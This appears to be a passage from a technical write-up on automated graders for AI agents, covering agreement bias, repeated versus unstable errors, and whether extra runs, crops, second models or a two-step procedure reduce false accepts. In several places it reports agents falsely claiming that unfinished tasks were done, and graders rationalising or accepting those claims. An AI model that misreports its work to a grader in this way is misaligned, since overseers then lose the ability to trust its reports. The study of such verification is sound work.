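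In the simplest version, called zero-shot because the model saw no worked examples, the model judged each clip in a single call. Runs were correct on 69.0% of the clips on average, but all three runs were correct on only 26 clips (60.5%). Verdicts changed between runs on 7 clips, and all three runs were wrong on the other 10, nine of which showed typically developing children.

If the system had flagged a child only when all three runs did, the share of typically developing children flagged would have dropped from 37.6% for an average run to 29.0% (9 of 31). If the runs had also been independent and these children's clips all equally likely to be flagged, the share would have dropped to 5.3%, or fewer than two children. The rule would have kept 9 or 10 of the 12 autistic children, but about half of the children it flagged would still have been typically developing.

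A later version split the work between two calls. The first turned the video into a table of timestamped events, such as a child not looking up when called. The second gave a verdict based only on that table and the child's age. No typically developing child was flagged in every run any longer, but all three runs now missed the same five autistic children.

| Version | Single-run accuracy | Clips right in all three runs | Typical children flagged in all three | Autistic children missed in all three |
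|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 69.0% | 26 (60.5%) | 9 | 1 |
| Two calls | 77.5% | 29 (67.4%) | 0 | 5 |
| Two calls, stricter rules for observations | 81.4% | 31 (72.1%) | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with an evidence scorer | 86.0% | 32 (74.4%) | 0 | 3 |

(The 31 in the third row and the 1 in the first follow from the published rates at which verdicts changed.)

The stricter rules allowed the first call to record a failure to respond only if it also named what the adult had done, such as calling the child's name twice. The last version then replaced the second call's verdict with arithmetic. Each observed behaviour has a weight of

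ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

For repetitive movements such as hand-flapping, Li and colleagues assumed a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86, which gives a weight of ln(0.88/0.14), or 1.84. An uncertain observation counts for a quarter of its weight, and the six social behaviours together can contribute at most 1.5. The program adds up the weights and flags any child whose total reaches 1.5.

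This scorer correctly identified two of the five autistic children. In every run, their tables had contained enough evidence, but the second call had still judged them to be typical. The other three children had nearly empty tables each time, so no way of reading the tables could have identified them.

The same difference matters when grading screenshots. In the config.json example, a grader might detect the dot that marks unsaved changes and explain it away, or it might not detect the dot at all. A program that applies a fixed rule to the grader's recorded observations could correct the first error but not the second.

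The study included only 12 autistic children, too few to give reliable rates. The team also set the scorer's threshold on an earlier run over the same clips. When the team left out the clip being scored while choosing the threshold, recall fell from 63.9% to between 58% and 61%, still above the 47.2% from the second call's verdicts on the same tables. The scorer did not make verdicts steadier, since 8 clips changed between runs with it and 7 without it. Its arithmetic never varies, so the 8 changes with the scorer came from the event tables.

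### Agreement bias

When graders of computer-using agents repeat an error, it is usually that they pass a failed attempt. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to "agreement bias", a strong tendency to favour whatever is in the model's context window (its input). The grader often rationalises the agent's mistake in its explanation.

One study tested graders on more than 1,200 attempts from OSWorld and from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that require looking at images. On the web tasks, five models without extended reasoning passed 82% to 90% of the successful attempts but caught only 50% to 54% of the failed ones. In one kind of task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain type. It searched for the product and put the first result in the cart, without sorting by price or completing the purchase, and the grader passed the attempt.

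Much of the material consisted of screenshots, and the bias also appeared when the agent ran on a very different model from the grader, so a preference for text written by the grader itself or by similar models does not explain it well. Ignorance does not explain it well either, because the same models gave sensible answers when asked in advance how people normally complete such a task. The team based its remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, on this finding.

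Majority voting did little to reduce the bias. The figures below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "failures caught" columns give the true-negative rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the grader correctly marks as failed.

| Method | VisualWebArena: successes passed | VisualWebArena: failures caught | OSWorld: successes passed | OSWorld: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 89% | 54% | 97% | 59% |
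| Most common of eight runs | 90% | 52% | 94% | 61% |
| One run with extended reasoning | 88% | 61% | 94% | 74% |

Voting reportedly raised accuracy on OSWorld from 65% to 69%. That is hard to reconcile with the table, whose figures imply a gain of only about one point at the agent's 22% success rate.

The comparison also changes both the number of runs and the temperature, from one run at 0 to eight runs at 1.5, a very high setting. Andrade and colleagues warn that a higher temperature makes hallucinations more likely, so voting may have corrected some errors while the temperature added others. A single run at 1.5 would separate the two effects.

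### Why a failed majority vote does not settle the matter

The published rates don't show whether requiring unanimity would also have failed, because they are based on majority verdicts, which don't show how close each vote was.

On VisualWebArena, the majority vote passed 48 of every 100 failed attempts. A unanimity rule would pass only those that received all eight votes, and the majority result can't be used to tell how many did. On these figures, an eight-run unanimity rule could therefore have a false-accept rate anywhere from 0% to 48%.

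The two rules may differ by more than the gap between five votes and eight. The grader could answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as a pass. If the program counted the three labels separately, an attempt could pass with four votes for "success", as long as the other four were split between the other two labels.

To predict the effect of requiring unanimity, a team needs the number of "success" votes for each attempt, with true failures and true successes listed separately. The invented counts below show two ways 100 failed attempts could produce the published true-negative rate of 52%.

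| "Success" votes out of eight | If most errors repeat | If most errors are unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 to 7 | 8 | 43 |
| 0 to 4 | 52 | 52 |
| False accepts, majority rule | 48 | 48 |
| False accepts, unanimity rule | 40 | 5 |

The same counts for the successful attempts would show how many valid passes the stricter rule rejects. They would also give the results for any smaller number of runs, using the subset count that Tironi and colleagues recommend.

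The closest evidence from another grader suggests a result between the two columns. In *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V wrongly passed an average of 24 failed attempts per run, and 17 failed attempts passed both runs. Eight runs at a temperature of 1.5 would probably remove more of these errors than two runs did.

### Leniency in newer graders

The graders in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward*, from July 2026, shows that the bias persists in newer models, though the best ones have much less of it. The benchmark contains 1,019 attempts on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements.

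Twenty-three of the 27 graders recognized a larger share of successes than of failures. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one across all graders and about two to one among the strongest. In two thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an unfinished task.

The paper describes leniency as the leading error of every grader. Leniency is common, but the paper's own accuracy table shows that GPT-5.2 was more often too strict. It caught 92.2% of failures and passed only 73.0% of successes, which works out to about 45 wrong passes and 119 wrong fails.

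| Grader | Successes passed | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

The hard subset has 284 attempts, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. It was built to include many failures that look like successes, so the last column overstates how often a grader would err in ordinary use.

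These graders rely heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's stated thoughts and action log changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas varying the screenshots shown to the grader changed only 5% to 7%. In one failed attempt, graders judged the task done because of the agent's account, although the required "git status" command never appeared in the terminal.

An agent's false claim of this kind is part of the input, so the grader reads it on every run. In the config.json example, the grader invents the confirmation message while writing its reply, so another run may not produce it.

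However, removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, because the log also contains useful information, such as what the agent typed. Removing only the thoughts lowered it by 1.8 points. When ZeroGUI left out the agent's messages, its precision rose but its recall fell, so the better choice depends on whether false positives or false negatives matter more.

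By default, the graders saw only the last five screenshots, so the decisive one was sometimes missing. If a mistake left no trace in those five, every run would lack the evidence of it. When the team applied eight graders to attempts from OSWorld, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps. Adding screenshots does not generally help, since accuracy on the main benchmark showed no trend as their number increased from 1 to 16.

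### How often current graders repeat an error

*OSReward* also roughly estimates how many errors a second run would repeat. The team reran some graders on identical input at a temperature of 0.7. Overall accuracy stayed nearly the same, but 6% to 9% of verdicts changed.

When two pass/fail verdicts on an item differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If each run is wrong on a share e of the items and the two runs disagree on a share d, both are therefore wrong on

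e − d/2

GPT-5.5, the steadiest of these graders, was wrong on 10.5% of the attempts. With d at 6%, both runs would be wrong on 7.5% of attempts, so a second run would repeat about 71% of the errors in the first. Independent errors would coincide on only about 1% of attempts. (If the 6% counts attempts whose verdict changed at any point over several runs, two runs disagree less often and the repeated share is even higher.)

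GLM-4.5V, a much weaker grader, repeated 39 of its 59 errors (66%) in *CUARewardBench*. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and settings differ, but it suggests that a better grader makes fewer errors, and that the errors it still makes are not much less likely to recur.

Graders from different companies also share errors, but fewer. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.71 between the top graders. Two graders with that kappa that are each wrong on about 11% of attempts would disagree on about 14% and both be wrong on about 4%, so roughly a third of one grader's errors would recur in the other.

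The benchmark's team trained its own grader partly on unstable errors. It looked for attempts that the model misjudged when it always took the most likely token but judged correctly in some random samples. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, which has no correct verdict to strengthen if every sampled reply contains the same wrong one.

### Images that reliably mislead a model

Sometimes the picture alone causes the repeated error. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for photographs in which vision-language models report objects that are not there. The search had four steps:

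1. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. A second method adjusted computer-generated pictures until the model under test answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector found no leopard.
2. A search program used the descriptions and pictures to find similar real photographs in a very large web collection.
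3. The program kept the photographs on which the model answered "yes" and the detector found nothing.
4. It retrieved up to 50 close neighbours of each remaining photograph, tested them in the same way and grouped the ones that also fooled the model.

For three models, this produced more than 19,000 groups containing about 950,000 photographs. Some mistakes have an obvious source. For example, PaliGemma, a small Google model, reported fireboats in pictures of water cannons, which often appear in photographs of fireboats. Stranger mistakes include PaliGemma reporting leopards in photographs of beads and a LLaVA-NeXT model reporting dams in pictures of cartoon frogs and orange leaves.

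The detector could have missed real objects, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten photographs for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the reports were hallucinations.

They also asked the question in 11 ways. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" for 82% and 79% of the photographs on average. PaliGemma's average was 72%, but only 31% with a question that resembled its training data. The photographs misled other models less often, on average 18% of the time for the largest Qwen2-VL model and 11% for Llama 3.2.

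These results show that an error can recur across similar photographs and different wordings, which is not quite the same as recurring across runs. A model can give "yes" only a slightly higher probability than "no", and repeated sampling would then return a mixture of the two. But an answer that stays the same under most changes of wording is unlikely to have such a small margin every time, so many of these photographs probably have a p close to 1. Such photographs would raise the floor on false accepts.

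A grader of office work could make the same kind of mistake, reporting a confirmation message that isn't there because the rest of the screen looks as it usually does after a file is saved. But DASH tested everyday objects in photographs, so its rates are weak evidence of how often this happens with screenshots.

Further training on misleading photographs raised PaliGemma's accuracy on a separate test of such images from 56.4% to 68.0%, but slightly reduced its performance on some other tasks.

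### A definition and a test from text-only models

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition of a repeated error for text-only models. A model first answered each question by always choosing the most likely next token. For each wrong answer, the model then generated 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. The error counted as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the first answer. A separate language model compared meanings by checking whether each answer implied the other.

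Requiring the same wrong answer in all 15 samples is a demanding standard, since a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 would meet it only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes agreement more likely, so the same model would have fewer self-consistent errors at a higher temperature.

Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total in larger models, leaving a smaller share that voting can correct.

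Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting wrong answers. One, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. A wide spread suggests an error. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

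The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The drop in semantic entropy's score from 0.882 to 0.461 follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples mean the same thing, there is no spread to measure, and a repeated error looks at least as certain as a correct answer. The other methods do not compare samples, so their lower scores are more informative. Even the model's internal activity gave a weaker signal for errors the model always made.

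The models tended to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Reasoning can make errors rarer but more alike

Many current graders write a long reasoning trace before their verdict. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects a model's wrong answers. The study used Qwen3, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the model's weights. This isolates the effect of reasoning, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in training and size.

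The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, at a temperature of 0.6. For each question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

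Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is the number of those that are a. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, and of those six, four are 12, one is 15 and one is 20. Then C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

These are the averages for the smaller model:

| Question set | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 |
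| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 |

The larger model's averages also rose on all five sets, so wrong answers coincided more in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same questions, and Althoubi puts more weight on the consistent pattern than on the probability.

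With reasoning on, the model gets fewer questions wrong, and its wrong answers may coincide more simply because the remaining questions each have one especially tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that each mode had answered wrongly at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions. In the other nine, wrong answers still coincided more with reasoning on, and the median increase was 0.124, compared with 0.133 without this restriction.

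Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of questions that a model got right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. For voting, the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five question sets, and none was reliably better than a plain majority vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with errors when it was on.

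These results transfer to pass/fail grading only by analogy. Two wrong verdicts on an item that should fail are always both "pass", so C is always 1, whereas two wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ. The pass probability p can still change. Reasoning might reduce the number of these items that the grader ever passes, while pushing p closer to 1 on those it still sometimes passes.

That would affect which grader to choose. Suppose that, without reasoning, 30 of 100 items that should fail each have a 0.7 chance of passing a run, and the rest never pass. With reasoning, only 15 can pass, but each has a 0.98 chance. The reasoning grader then makes fewer false accepts on a single run, about 15 compared with 21, but more when an item must pass all three runs, about 14 compared with 10. A team can check for this by grading the same labelled failures several times with and without reasoning,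 and comparing how many pass every run.

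## Varying the prompt, the image or the model between runs

Agreement between two runs is stronger evidence when the runs would go wrong on different items, because a false accept then requires two different mistakes on the same item. A team can try to achieve this by changing the image, wording, model or grading procedure between runs. Each change exposes only the errors that depend on what the team changed.

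The arithmetic for repeated runs needs only a small extension. Let p and q be the probabilities that two different graders pass a particular failed item. If their verdicts on any fixed item are independent, the share of failed items that pass both is the average of pq:

average of pq = (average of p)(average of q) + covariance of p and q

Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second graders wrongly accept a given item. When the same grader runs twice, q equals p, so their covariance across items is the variance of p. If two different graders have the same average and the same variance, their covariance cannot exceed that variance, so requiring both to accept produces, on average, at most as many false accepts as requiring one grader to accept twice.

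In the divided example, the grader always passed 60 of the 600 failed items, and 80 of the 400 successful items were unstable. Suppose a second grader has the same profile, but some of its difficult items are different.

| Shared difficult items | Valid passes | False accepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (equivalent to one grader run twice) | 340 | 66.7 | 83.6% |
| Half | 330 | 43.0 | 88.5% |
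| None | 320 | 19.3 | 94.3% |

Valid passes fall too, because the two graders now also miss different successes.

### Changing the image

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, used distorted images to detect wrong answers to medical questions. For each image and question, their method works as follows:

1. The model gives one baseline answer at a temperature of 0.1.
2. It gives n more answers to the original image at a temperature of 1.0.
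3. It gives another n answers to distorted copies, which the program has slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or recoloured, with added noise.
4. The program groups all the answers by meaning. It either checks whether the answers imply each other or compares numerical representations of their text.
5. It calculates how suspicious the pattern of answers looks.

One of the scores is semantic entropy, the measure of spread that Tan and colleagues tested, which uses only the answers to the original image. Another, called VASE, also uses the distorted copies. If s₁ and s₂ hold the weights of the answer groups for the original and distorted images, VASE is the entropy of

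softmax(s₁ + (s₁ − s₂))

where softmax turns the numbers into probabilities.

The best result was VASE's AUROC of 0.891 with Qwen2.5-VL 7B on endoscopy questions. But semantic entropy reached 0.876 in the same setting, and Gautam and colleagues treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as small. On radiology questions, semantic entropy sometimes scored higher. Most of the signal therefore came from repeated sampling, at least for Qwen. Distortion helped more with the medical model Med-Gemma, raising AUROC from 0.650 to 0.725 with one prompt.

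Accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 15 answers of each kind, so reaching that level takes at least 21 calls per question. That number suits a score that measures spread but is far too high for a unanimity rule. The study tested question answering, not grading, and a language model labelled the answers by comparing each with a verified one.

Random distortion is a poor choice for screenshots where the evidence is a few pixels wide. In the config.json example, added noise might hide the dot on the tab, while a crop that enlarges the dot is more likely to expose the error.

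*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested cropping on recordings of robot attempts. The benchmark has 2,197 recordings from 14 public sources, each labelled a success or a failure. A vision-language model first saw the task and four frames, and drew a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. A grader then judged the cropped recording. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of successes and failures judged correctly) rose from 0.773 to 0.797.

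That modest gain is the net result of cropping correcting 223 wrong verdicts and making 160 correct ones wrong. The grader had been wrong on roughly a quarter of the 2,166 attempts, so cropping corrected about two fifths of its errors. Accepting only verdicts that stay the same with and without cropping would leave 18% of attempts undecided. The error rate on the rest would be about 17%, compared with about 24% across all attempts without cropping. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, although the team used the most deterministic settings available.

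Giving each run a different camera view could also expose errors that a grader makes when it receives all the views together. In one attempt, the robot's gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. The open-weight model Gemma 4 received all three views together and passed the attempt. If each run had used a single view and a pass had required all runs to agree, the other two views would probably have led to a rejection. However, the same rule would reject valid results whenever one camera's view is blocked.

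None of these changes helps if the grader hardly uses the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) made controlled changes to the question, image and response given to 26 multimodal judges, and found that the judges systematically neglected some of their input. A grader that ignores a screenshot will give the same verdict on a rotated copy. To detect this, a team needs a change that should reverse the verdict, such as swapping the final screenshot for one that clearly shows a failure.

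### Changing the wording

Rewording the prompt can expose a verdict that depends on a particular phrase, the order of the options or the name of a label, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors remain after such changes in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using text-only questions from finance exams and company accounts.

One study tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with ten kinds of change, including paraphrases, translations, reordered options and irrelevant extra text. Each observation covered one question, one kind of change and three variants. A consistency score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the answers to the original and its variants agreed.

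| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All observations | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency is clearly informative, since inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often. Yet 60% of all errors were in the high-consistency group, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. (The paper also reports that 5.05% of all observations were wrong with perfect consistency. That would be about 96% of the 1,213, so its two measures of identical answers evidently differ.)

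Some changes made the wrong answers vary more often than others did. When the variants reordered the options, relabeled them or reworded the incorrect ones, the wrong answers were identical in every high-consistency error. They were identical in about 69% of such errors for paraphrases and 70% for prompts that asked for different reasoning.

Adding a second model helped less than it would have if the two models' errors were independent. On the 4,264 observations common to both, the models shared 159 high-consistency errors, 3.54 times the expected 44.92. This ratio probably understates the overlap, because the expected number implies that each model was wrong on about 10% of the observations, which is close to the rate for all errors and about twice the rate for high-consistency ones. The models shared 282 errors of any kind, 6.3 times the expected number.

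Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that combining models does not detect these errors. If the two models were wrong equally often, each made about 438 errors, of which 282 (about 64%) were shared. The second model would therefore have avoided about a third of the first model's errors.

Rewording the prompt also seems to do little to improve graders of computer-using agents. Andrade and colleagues tried 28 scoring templates, some with renamed labels or reordered criteria. The grader labelled an average of 70% of attempts successful across the templates, when only 57% were. In *CUARewardBench*, adding a second model improved precision, but adding a second prompt for the same model did not.

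### Changing the model

Running a different model can expose errors that come from one model's training, visual perception or gaps in knowledge. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimous committees of models as judges of SQL database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote a query for each of 82 requests, giving 492 queries, and the same six served as judges. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten separate databases.

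The team tested every committee of one to six judges at temperature 0. A committee accepted a query only if all its members called it correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but less than about 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones.

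Adding a judge always makes a unanimity rule stricter, so TPR − FPR is the more useful measure. Its best value was just under 0.4 for a single judge and only slightly higher for pairs and trios.

The choice of models mattered at every committee size. Committees with both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models often ranked near the top, even though the two come from the same developer, while committees with weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. Results also depended on which model had written the queries. One judge had a TPR − FPR above 0.8 on queries by CodeLlama 34B, but CodeLlama's was about zero when it judged its own queries.

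The study did not test repeated runs, so its results do not show that using different models works better than running the best one repeatedly. The false-accept rates may also be imprecise, because most of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly, leaving few wrong queries to judge.

*FailBench* measures shared errors in visual grading more directly. For each pair among 13 graders, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both judged wrongly by the number that at least one judged wrongly. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 if two graders make exactly the same errors and 0 if they share none. The mean over all pairs was 0.28.

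Even graders with independent errors would have an IoU above zero. Two such graders, each wrong on a quarter of the attempts, would have an IoU of about 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 each had roughly that error rate, but their IoU was 0.27, so about 43% of one's errors recurred in the other, instead of the 25% expected from independent errors. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.46.

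The highest overlap, 0.82, was between two specialised graders that answered "failure" to almost everything. All 11 of the other graders misjudged the same 59 attempts.

The three strongest graders were all wrong on 134 attempts, about 6% of the benchmark. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on roughly 40. A majority vote among them scored 0.78, while the best one alone scored 0.76 at about a third of the cost. On assembly tasks that depended on physical contact, the vote scored only 0.55, and guessing scores 0.50.

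The team did not test a rule requiring all three to pass an attempt. Based on the shared errors, such a rule would let through at most 134 of the 1,176 failures, or 11%. The number of successes it would reject is unknown.

### The effect of a weak member

Adding judges can make a result worse. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o rate answers to questions about videos on a 1-to-5 scale, either alone or after reading reviews by four other models. Some reviewers were very lenient. Video-LLaVA, for example, gave nearly every system an average score close to 4.

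The reference ratings came from a debate between language models that had the correct answers. GPT-4o agreed with these ratings more when it worked alone than after it read the reviews. Working alone, it had a weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.60 on questions about social context. With the reviews, its kappa did not exceed 0.43 in any category. Choosing reviewers by their past agreement with the reference did not restore the lost performance overall.

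GPT-4o read the other opinions rather than counting them as votes, so a bad review could change its own judgement. When judges are called separately and must all agree, a weak judge can affect the result only through its verdict.

The effect then depends on how the weak judge errs. The table uses the earlier 1,000 items, 400 of them successes, and adds a third judge to two good graders that each pass 90% of successes and 20% of failures. It assumes that all errors are independent.

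| Third judge | Unanimity: valid passes / false accepts | Precision | Majority: valid passes / false accepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 292 / 5 | 98.4% | 389 / 62 | 86.2% |
| Tosses a coin | 162 / 12 | 93.1% | 360 / 120 | 75.0% |
| Always passes | 324 / 24 | 93.1% | 396 / 216 | 64.7% |
| Always fails | 0 / 0 | None | 324 / 24 | 93.1% |

Under unanimity, a judge that always returns a pass adds a call but doesn't change the verdict. A judge that passes at random half the time halves the number of valid passes without improving precision, and one that always returns a fail rejects everything. One of the specialised graders in *FailBench* came close to this last case, marking 28 of 30 successes as failures on recordings from its own source.

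Majority voting has the opposite weakness. With the lenient judge on the panel, an item passes whenever either good grader passes it, so false accepts rise from 24 to 216. A panel with the coin-tossing judge does no better than one good grader alone.

Under a unanimity rule, an additional judge's usefulness depends on how often it passes the successes and the failures that the existing graders already pass, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose one. A mediocre grader that reliably detects unsaved files could be more useful than a better one that misses the same failures as the existing graders.

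### Changing the procedure

Another approach keeps the model but changes the order in which it works. Self-Grounded Verification, the remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose for agreement bias, has two steps:

1. The model reads the task, sometimes with screenshots for context, and describes how people normally complete such a task. It does not see what the agent did.
2. The model reads this description together with the record of the agent's work, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict.

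For the config.json task, the first step might produce an instruction to save the file and check that the dot on the tab has disappeared, which gives the second step a specific detail to look for. The method targets errors in which the grader detects the evidence but still generates reasons to accept the result. It cannot help much if the grader fails to detect the dot, and Andrade and colleagues find that the remaining errors often come from poor integration of vision and language.

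These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper's November 2026 version, whose figures differ slightly from the earlier ones above.

| Method | Calls | VisualWebArena: successes passed | VisualWebArena: failures caught | OSWorld: successes passed | OSWorld: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Most common of eight runs | 8 | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
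| Self-Grounded Verification | 2 | 84% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| One run with extended reasoning | 1 | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Both combined | 2 | 86% | 70% | 91% | 86% |

The two-step method caught far more failures than the eight-run vote but passed 5 to 8 percentage points fewer successes. The gain depended on the model. Across both benchmarks, the share of failures caught rose from 40% to 65% with GPT-4.1 Mini and from 78% to 87% with GPT-5, which passed only one percentage point fewer successes.

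Some of the lost successes were doubtful. In the cheapest-product task, for example, the benchmark's script accepts the first search result if it happens to be the right product, but the two-step grader rejects the attempt because the agent never compared prices.

In a live test, the grader's feedback could prompt the agent to try again, so wrongly rejecting a success did less harm. The agent's success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 45% to 46% with the ordinary grader and to 54% with the two-step one. The two-step grader rejected a successful attempt in 7.4% of all tasks, but the agent still completed most of these, and only 0.8% of all tasks failed after such a rejection.

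The fairest comparison for the two-step method would be two ordinary runs that must both pass, since that also takes two calls. Andrade and colleagues did not test this, but their data allow an estimate. Over repeated samples on VisualWebArena, an ordinary run caught 48% of failures and passed 91% of successes, while the two-step method caught 70% of failures and passed 86% of successes.

Two ordinary runs would match that 70% only if the between-run correlation ρ among failures were about 0.12 or lower. On OSWorld, the limit is about 0.15. Both limits are far below the 0.64 calculated for GLM-4.5V in *CUARewardBench* and the range of 0.50 to 0.93 that Zhang and Martinez measured for text judges. With GLM-4.5V's correlations, two ordinary runs on VisualWebArena would catch about 57% of failures and pass 87% of successes. Changing the procedure therefore looks like a better use of the second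 call than repeating the same run. No published figures show whether eight unanimous runs would do better.

A team can also combine the approaches by writing a new description for each run. Andrade and colleagues report that several diverse descriptions improved the results further, and that weaker models can write useful descriptions for stronger ones.

### A test on a small labelled set

Because the best choice depends on the grader and the task, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring consistent errors on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new domain. A team can extend this into a direct comparison between more runs and more varied ones:

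1. Collect recent attempts by the agent in question, and have people label them. Include enough failures, since these determine the false-accept rate.
2. Grade each attempt five times with the same input and the settings planned for actual use.
3. Count the passes for each attempt, keeping true failures and true successes separate. A failure that passes all five runs is a repeated error, and one that passes one to four is an unstable error.
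4. Grade the same attempts with each candidate change, such as a crop, a second model or the two-step procedure.
5. Compare arrangements that use the same number of calls, counting both false accepts and valid passes.

The counts below are invented, for 100 failures and 100 successes.

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 70 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
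| True successes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 78 |

The grader has 12 repeated errors and 18 unstable ones. Tironi and colleagues' subset count gives the expected results for one, two or three runs from the same data. The last row assumes that the team also tested a second model and that 9 failures and 79 successes passed both.

| Arrangement (all must pass) | False accepts | Valid passes | Valid passes lost per false accept removed |
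|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 19.4 | 89.8 | |
| Two identical runs | 15.1 | 85.2 | 1.1 |
| Three identical runs | 13.5 | 82.1 | 1.3 |
| Five identical runs | 12.0 | 78.0 | 1.6 |
| One run each of two models | 9.0 | 79.0 | 1.0 |

Here the second model is the better choice if false accepts are harmful. It takes only two calls, leaves fewer false accepts than five identical runs, and keeps one more valid pass. If most wrong passes had changed between identical runs, a second or third run might have been enough, without the work of maintaining another model.

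The grader's explanations for its repeated errors can suggest what to change. If the grader never mentions the decisive detail, a crop or another model is worth trying. If it mentions the detail but dismisses it, the two-step procedure is more promising. If no screenshot contains the detail, changing the grader won't help, and the team needs other evidence, such as the saved file.

A set this small gives only rough estimates. With 12 repeated errors among 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 20%. Even if the team found none, the true share could be as high as about 3%. Picking the best of many variants also favours lucky results, so the team should confirm its choice on labelled attempts not used in the comparison. It should repeat the test when the grader or the agent changes, since the SQL committees performed very differently depending on whose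 work they judged.
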